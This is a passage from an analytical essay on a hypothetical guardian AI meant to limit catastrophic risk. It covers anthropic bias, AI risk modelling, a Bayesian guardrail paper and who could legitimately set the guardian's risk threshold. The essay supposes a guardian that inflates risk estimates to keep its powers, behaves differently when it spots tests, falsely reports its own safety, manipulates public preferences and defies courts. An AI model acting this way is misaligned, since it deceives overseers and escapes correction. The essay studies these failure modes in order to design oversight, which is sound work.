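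A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a model on smaller, more common disasters. If a guardian predicts one leak per 1,000 laboratory-years, 1,000 laboratories should have about one leak a year. Ten leaks in a year would be strong evidence that the prediction was too low. However, counting ordinary leaks would not show how likely a leak is to kill everyone.

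### Can survivors trust their own history?

Humanity's long survival may not be evidence of safety, because nobody can observe the past extinction of their own species. Tegmark and Bostrom raise this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, their response to fears about the Brookhaven collider. Even in a very dangerous universe, people would find that their own planet had survived so far, because nobody would be alive on the planets that had been destroyed.

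Milan Ćirković made a similar argument about asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), and developed it with Sandberg and Bostrom in 2010. Suppose half of 200 Earth-like planets suffer a severe catastrophe, and intelligent life later appears on all 100 of the undamaged planets but on only 10 of the damaged ones. Of the 110 planets with intelligent life, 9 per cent would show signs of a catastrophe, although the true rate was 50 per cent. Historians on these planets would underestimate the danger more than fivefold.

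One objection is that survival is still evidence that the world is safe. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving 5,000 years is 99.5 per cent in the safer world but only 0.7 per cent in the more dangerous one. Someone who treats survival as ordinary evidence should then consider the safer world about 150 times as likely. This calculation isn't obviously wrong just because only survivors can make it. If every member of a firing squad misses, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to, even though she couldn't have observed her own death. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

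Another objection is that the bias mainly hides events that leave few or no observers, since smaller disasters leave survivors who can count them. Some evidence may also be unaffected by the bias. According to Ord and colleagues, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it with a model of how quickly planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in a trillion per year. That approach can't be used for engineered viruses, which have no comparable history.

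For a guardian, the dispute matters less than it seems, because a clean record would be weak evidence of low risk even without the bias. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* is too short to show that the natural risk is below 1 in a million per year. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, so their record gives an upper bound of roughly 4 per cent per year.

### What AI risk models can measure

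Estimates of the risk from AI face the same difficulties with much less data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts that focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. The participants hoped that combining several weak sources of evidence could at least give estimates to the nearest power of ten. Risk models may also be useful for ranking precautions. For example, two models could give different estimates of the expected damage from cyberattacks but still show that the same defence would reduce it most.

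Researchers can also test some steps in a risk model. For example, they can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task and compare the result with the figure the modellers assumed. This resembles nuclear practice, where analysts have found that the failure rates they assume for individual components generally match experience.

They can't check the final estimate in this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened and records of near misses are poor. The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five stages, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that an AI system can complete each one. If these abilities are independent, the chance that it can complete all five is 1 in 100,000. But if any system that can complete one stage can complete them all, the chance is 1 in 10. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, although AI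 abilities tend to improve together. This is the same kind of mistake as treating Fukushima's generators as independent.

Most of these models cover only a few scenarios, so they may underestimate the total risk. If the known scenarios really add up to 1 in 1,000 per year, the total is above the guardian's upper threshold, whatever the modellers left out. But if they add up to 1 in 10 million, omitted scenarios could still push the total above the lower threshold. Such models are therefore more useful for showing that a guardian should act than for showing that it should stop.

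American nuclear analysts have missed whole categories of accident. They began to model fires in detail only after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. They later added accidents during shutdown and low-power operation, after a French study found that core damage could sometimes be about as frequent then as at full power. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that analysts typically don't quantify the risk from "unknown unknowns".

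### When the guardian judges its own threshold

The nuclear industry divides responsibility for its estimates. A plant's owner calculates the core damage frequency, NRC staff review the calculation, and the NRC doesn't base its decision on that number alone. Participants in the AI workshop similarly thought that an organisation shouldn't audit developers it also provides services to. A guardian would be operator, assessor and regulator, because it would take the precautions, estimate the remaining risk, and use that estimate to decide whether it may continue.

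A plant's owner benefits from a low estimate of the plant's risk, which may save the cost of another safety system. A guardian that wants to keep its powers benefits from a high estimate of r, the risk it exists to reduce, and a low estimate of g, the risk it adds itself. Even an honest guardian could bias its estimates this way, because a system that cares only about preventing catastrophe may resolve every doubt in favour of more control.

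Even a small bias in the guardian's estimate could have a large effect. Suppose r is really 0.5 in a million, half the lower threshold. If the guardian overestimates it by a factor of three, it gets 1.5 in a million and keeps its powers. Outsiders would struggle to detect an error of that size. Siu and colleagues report that older assessments of American reactors typically had uncertainty ranges of a factor of ten or more, even without counting doubts about the models themselves.

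A second AI could review the guardian's estimates, but it might make the same mistakes. If each system makes a serious error 1 time in 100, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 time in 10,000. If half of the guardian's errors come from training data that the reviewer shares, both will be wrong about 1 time in 200. Jackson and colleagues describe a related problem, "epistemic circularity", which arises when modellers use AI systems to estimate the risks of AI. They don't rule out AI estimates, but want independent validation and human oversight.

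Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should estimate a risk and another should try to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other. A guardian would need some critics to search for dangers it had missed and others to argue that it had exaggerated the risk to justify its powers.

Human auditors could also stage harmless attacks without warning. If they staged 3,000 and the guardian caught them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attacks of the same kind. This would test its ability to detect attacks, but not its estimate of how many real ones to expect. A very capable system might also recognise the tests and behave differently during them.

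The guardian's success would make its estimates harder to check. If no attacks occur, people can't easily tell whether the guardian deterred them or nobody was planning any. For small hazards, the builders could have it supervise some randomly chosen laboratories less closely and compare their minor accidents with those at the others, but this experiment would be unsafe with an extinction-level pathogen.

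### Would a superintelligent system estimate better?

Perhaps people should simply trust a superintelligent guardian because it would estimate these risks much better than they could. It could probably find flaws that human reviewers miss, compare thousands of models, and notice connections between hazards that specialists study separately. Jackson and colleagues accept that AI systems may match or exceed human forecasters in some contexts. Refusing to use such a system's estimates could itself cause a catastrophe.

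A century without a catastrophe gives the same upper bound on the annual risk, 3 per cent, however intelligent the person or machine that studies it. A superintelligent guardian would have to base its much lower estimate on other evidence, such as biology or the behaviour of people who might attack. That estimate might be excellent, but people couldn't confirm it by waiting to see what happened.

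People could test the guardian's other forecasts. If events to which it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, it is probably good at predicting events of that kind. Even forecasts of 1 in a million are testable if it makes millions of them about independent events, such as failures of mass-produced electronic parts. But success with electronic parts may not carry over to human extinction, which depends on new technologies and on people who may change their plans. A guardian could also forecast honestly when people can check the answer and exaggerate when they can't.

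The builders could rely less on the guardian's judgement by making its strongest powers expire unless outside assessors agree that the risk is still above the threshold. If the assessors wrongly refused to agree, people would face more risk of catastrophe. If the powers continued by default instead, mistakes would tend to leave people under more control than they needed. Better risk estimates would make both mistakes rarer but wouldn't show which is worse.

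The guardian's own estimate of its risk, g, deserves the least trust. A flaw in its goals could both make it dangerous and give it a reason to report that it was safe, and greater intelligence would make the false report more convincing. The builders would need an independent estimate of g before switching the guardian on.

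## Who could legitimately set a guardian AI's threshold?

Outside assessors could report whether a guardian had met its threshold, but someone would first have to set it. Industrial regulators have a legal mandate, publish their reasons and answer to courts or a parliament, but no existing body has a comparable role for a worldwide catastrophe. The choice might fall to the company that builds the guardian, one government, a treaty body, the world's people or the guardian itself.

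### The developer

The company that builds a guardian would probably understand it best, and could choose a threshold without waiting years for a treaty. It could also publish its reasons and invite comments. But it would have no mandate from the people at risk, who could not overrule it. Other industries rarely work like this. According to the European think tank CFG, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals.

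People who build powerful AI may also be unusually willing to take risks. In the survey project *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point went with about 0.2 points more support for developing AI further. This is only a correlation, and the respondents weren't AI developers. But the heads of the leading companies fit the pattern. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of disaster of about 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build AI. They may believe that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. Even so, a threshold based on their conduct would be extremely loose.

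Competition could loosen the threshold further. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it.

### One government

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She asks how to make such a project safer, without arguing for or against it. Her main proposal is that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts to set acceptable levels of risk. The board might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control over the AI than of too much power in too few hands.

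The project's engineers would have to present a safety case to the board before each major step, such as training a new model or giving it access to more systems. They could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling appointments on the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If a supermajority meant four of the five, one party's members could not approve a dangerous step alone.

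This board would have a legal mandate, and Congress could change its powers. A single project would also remove the pressure from domestic rivals that weakens company thresholds. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to stick to technical safety as far as possible, and, as Hansson argued, how much risk to accept isn't a technical question. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that fear of falling behind an adversary could influence how much risk the board tolerates.

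The larger problem is that the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's population. An American who thought the threshold too loose could vote for a different Congress, but a Nigerian facing the same risk would have no vote. If the guardian also monitored Nigerian laboratories, it would be policing Nigerians under foreign rules they had no part in making.

### A treaty body

A treaty could give governments on every continent a say. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that companies racing to build superintelligence face a collective action problem, and that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The proposed agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, not to govern a guardian AI, but setting a threshold raises a similar problem. Suppose one group of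 countries keeps the yearly risk from its own laboratories below 1 in a million, while another allows 1 in 10,000. Everyone then faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, however careful the first group is.

Governments can consent to a treaty, publish its terms and agree on how to amend it. But some governments don't represent their people, and each can refuse to sign until the others give it what it wants. States can also withdraw, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A guardian couldn't exempt a country that withdrew, because a pathogen released there could spread worldwide. It would have to keep enforcing the threshold against a government that no longer consented, which would make the arrangement much more like imperial rule.

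### A worldwide vote or a citizens' assembly

A worldwide vote would let the people at risk decide directly. But voters in a dictatorship couldn't choose freely, and voters anywhere would have little reason to study the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million. A citizens' assembly could handle the second problem better, because its members could spend weeks questioning experts. If organisers chose 1,000 members at random from the whole world, about 40 would be Americans.

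Random selection matters because volunteers can hold very unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The wording and dates differed, but an assembly of people who attend such events would probably ask for a much stricter guardian than an assembly of AI researchers would.

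Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, planned to study how such a group could decide. In a call for proposals for its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA (2024) sought tools to help "diverse groups of stakeholders" deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds for AI. It offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million for this work. The problems included how to run representative discussions and how to find "quantitative bargaining solutions", meaning formal methods for combining what different people want. ARIA funded six teams, whose backgrounds included economics, law and philosophy.

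ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current web page, says the programme refocused in May 2026 on software for producing mathematical proofs and on applying them to cybersecurity, because AI had advanced faster than the agency projected. Neither of the two technical areas now listed covers public deliberation. ARIA had said earlier that contracts in the six teams' part of the programme wouldn't change, so their research may have continued. But even the original plan would have produced only methods for choosing a threshold, and somebody with authority would still have had to use them.

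### How much catastrophe risk would people accept?

The best available evidence comes from a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of them wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, would allow the same total risk over a century. A guardian set at this upper threshold would therefore permit, for the sake of freedom, a risk that half the respondents refused even in return for those benefits.

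Eighty per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. This suggests that people would accept long delays for safety, but it doesn't show where they would want to stop. A guardian would need to know whether the same people would wait another ten years to remove the last 0.5 per cent.

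Ninety-four per cent of survey respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel says kills about 150 people a year. An extinction risk of about 1 in 53 million per year would cause the same expected number of deaths, so this standard is roughly 50 times stricter than HSE's broadly acceptable level. But respondents gave up nothing by asking for airline safety, and few can have had an extinction threshold in mind. Noetel uses the results to argue for AI-specific regulation. He also reports that only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to make AI safe, which is another difficulty for a developer that wants to set the threshold itself.

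Americans are more divided. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after Anthropic employees publicly warned about extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent to continue it. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, covered the same poll in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), which reports that 43 per cent would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37 per cent would accept the risk to keep its lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

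Pollsters in these surveys asked whether people would give up faster progress or a national lead, but living under a guardian would mean giving up privacy and some liberty. A more useful survey would have people choose between, for example, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 with ordinary policing and a yearly risk of 1 in a million with monitoring in every home. Pollsters would also have to word each choice in several ways, as Tversky and Kahneman did.

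### One threshold for the cautious and the bold

Someone who thinks a chemical plant is too dangerous can sometimes move away, and someone who doesn't mind the risk can buy a cheap house beside it, but nobody can move away from a guardian AI's threshold. A loose threshold exposes cautious people to a chance of extinction that they never agreed to, while a strict one makes bolder people live under controls they think are pointless. Having no guardian isn't neutral either, because it exposes cautious people to whatever risk the bolder ones create.

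The result also depends on how people combine their views. Suppose five people name the highest yearly risk they would accept: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and zero. The average is about 1 in 4,500, almost entirely because of the person who would accept 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000. If everyone can veto a risk above their own limit, the threshold is zero and the guardian never stops.

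The median is the hardest of these to manipulate. If the boldest person exaggerated by naming 1 in 10, the average would rise to about 1 in 50, but the median wouldn't move. The median also gives a majority what it wants in one sense, since three of the five people set their limit at 1 in 100,000 or lower and three set it at 1 in 100,000 or higher. But it gives the two most cautious people no reason to accept a risk they consider too high. In Hansson's view, whoever imposes a risk owes a justification to each person exposed.

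People who must share one threshold can still meet it in different ways. One country might supervise its laboratories closely and leave everyone else alone, while another might ban the most dangerous experiments and supervise the rest lightly. The guardian would only need to check that both plans kept the total risk low enough. Fewer people would then live under rules they hate, although this wouldn't help anyone who objects to the threshold itself.

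### Letting the guardian infer the threshold

A guardian could also study what billions of people say and do, and estimate what risk they would accept if they understood the choice. That would include people who can't vote freely, and it might capture people's views better than a single number on a ballot. But people who live with a risk haven't necessarily accepted it, which was the main objection to Starr's method. Predicting consent also doesn't replace getting it, just as a surgeon has to ask a conscious patient for consent even when she is sure the patient would agree.

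The guardian would also have an interest in the answer, as it would when estimating its own performance. It could even change the preferences it was measuring. For example, it could publicise every near miss, frighten people into wanting a stricter threshold, and then accurately report that preference.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI is considering and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, C. The guardrail could learn how likely harm is, but C would come from outside the system. To estimate the probability of harm, the guardrail compares many theories of how the world works and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. In its main version, it uses the highest probability of harm from any credible theory. If the true theory is among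 the credible ones, the real risk can't be higher than this.

A second number, α, determines which theories count as credible. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and counts a theory as credible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories about an action have weights of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The first gives a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, the second 10 per cent, and the third 100 per cent.

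| α | Credible theories | Probability of harm used | Result if C is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The first | 0.1% | Allow |
| 0.05 | The first and second | 10% | Block |
| 0.005 | All three | 100% | Block |

The evidence is the same in every row, so whoever chooses α can have as much influence as whoever chooses C. A very low α in effect gives the most pessimistic expert a veto.

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simple game. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options, for up to 25 turns, and dies if its reward is too high. They ran 10,000 games and varied the risk threshold, C. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When C was 10 per cent, the agent often died even under a guardrail that used the true probabilities, because a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns gives about a 93 per cent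 chance of dying.

The paper's main text refers to "some acceptable level" of risk but does not specify who should choose it. That is reasonable in a mathematical paper, but even a perfect guardrail would need a legitimate source for the threshold, C. The guardrail would also cover only part of a guardian's job. It could limit g, the risk from the guardian's own actions, by blocking dangerous ones. But a guardian cannot reduce r, the risk from everyone else, by doing nothing, so the builders would need a separate threshold for when it must act.

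### Changing the threshold later

Legislatures and courts can change industrial limits, and people would want to change a guardian's threshold too, for example if they discovered a new danger or found the guardian's controls worse to live under than they had expected. If the builders fixed the threshold permanently to prevent tampering, every later generation would have to live with one generation's judgement.

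If a threshold is easy to change, people could tighten it each time they were frightened. Suppose a simple majority can make it ten times stricter, but loosening it takes two-thirds. Three votes to tighten it would bring it from 1 in 10,000 per year to 1 in 10 million, and slightly more than a third of voters could then keep it there indefinitely. To prevent this, the builders could make every tightening expire after, say, five years unless people voted to renew it.

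Hastings-Woodhouse would let her board take reversible decisions by simple majority and require a supermajority for those that might be irreversible. Changes to a guardian's threshold are harder to classify, because loosening it could lead to extinction and tightening it could lead to control that people can never escape. A simple majority might be enough for a temporary tightening, which is the most reversible change if the extra powers really do end. Any permanent change, in either direction, might need a supermajority.

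In her project, any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, and keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. People under a guardian could have a similar way to pause it. A biologist whose laboratory the guardian searched every day might ask a court to suspend the searches for a week while it heard her case. But pausing a guardian is less clearly safe than halting a training run, because an attacker might use that week.

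A usurper could seize any lawful process for changing the threshold. A dictator who controlled the vote, for example, could order the guardian to restrict his opponents more tightly. The builders could require approval from bodies in several countries and a year's delay before a change took effect. That would make a coup harder, but if people found that the threshold was dangerously loose, they would remain exposed for a year before a correction took effect.

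### Dividing the roles

People could set the threshold, an independent body could estimate the risk, and the guardian could act only while the estimate was above the threshold, so that nobody would have to trust a single body with all three tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar division for the AGI project, with a separate team that only estimates risk. She draws on a 1983 US National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, which warned that mixing estimates with decisions can distort the estimates and make people trust them less. The Council didn't recommend separate staffs, because they might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify separation anyway, with frequent meetings to share information.

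The independent body would have great power if its experts disagreed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero. In its survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This may be because studying the subject reveals a real danger, or because worried people are more likely to study it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants board members who understand catastrophic AI risks, which is sensible but might favour people with high estimates.

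Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million per year and nine people estimate the risk. Five put it at 1 in 100,000 and four at 1 in 10 million. If the median is used, the guardian must act. Replacing one of the five with someone who agrees with the four would lower the median to 1 in 10 million, and the guardian would have to stop. The power to appoint estimators could therefore matter more than the power to set the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold should also decide in advance how to appoint the estimators, how to combine their estimates and how much weight to give to the worst plausible case.

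A treaty body seems the least bad choice for setting the threshold, because it can have a legal mandate and a procedure for amendment without belonging to one country. An assembly of randomly chosen people could partly make up for the treaty body's distance from the public by proposing a range. Governments would then have to choose a number within that range or publish their reasons for going outside it.

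### Could any procedure be enough?

Someone could accept all these safeguards and still deny that anyone can have the authority to set the threshold. Extinction would kill people who voted against the risk and prevent the birth of others who had no vote. People also haven't agreed on how to decide. The average and the median of the five answers above differ by a factor of about 22, and a vote on which one to use would need its own voting rule.

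The hardest part of this objection is enforcement. A regulator has authority over a nuclear plant partly because it can shut the plant down. A guardian strong enough to stop any attacker could probably also defy any court, so it would obey a new threshold only if its builders had successfully designed it to.

One argument for an imperfect procedure is that a guardian with no agreed threshold would still stop somewhere, or never stop, and its developer or an accident of its training would determine which. Governments already make decisions about war and nuclear deterrence that endanger people who object, and they couldn't govern if they waited for unanimity. A flawed procedure can also rule out thresholds that nearly everyone rejects. If an assembly agreed only that the threshold should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, the range would span a factor of 100, compared with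 about 19 orders of magnitude for the industrial criteria. A published number would also give critics something specific to challenge, as ONR's dose figure did for Fingleton.

This is a good argument against building a guardian with no threshold, but it doesn't show that anyone should build a guardian. Better voting rules can't solve the enforcement problem. If people can't make the guardian adopt a new threshold, a fair vote gives them no control over it, and might lead them to switch on a machine they would otherwise have refused.
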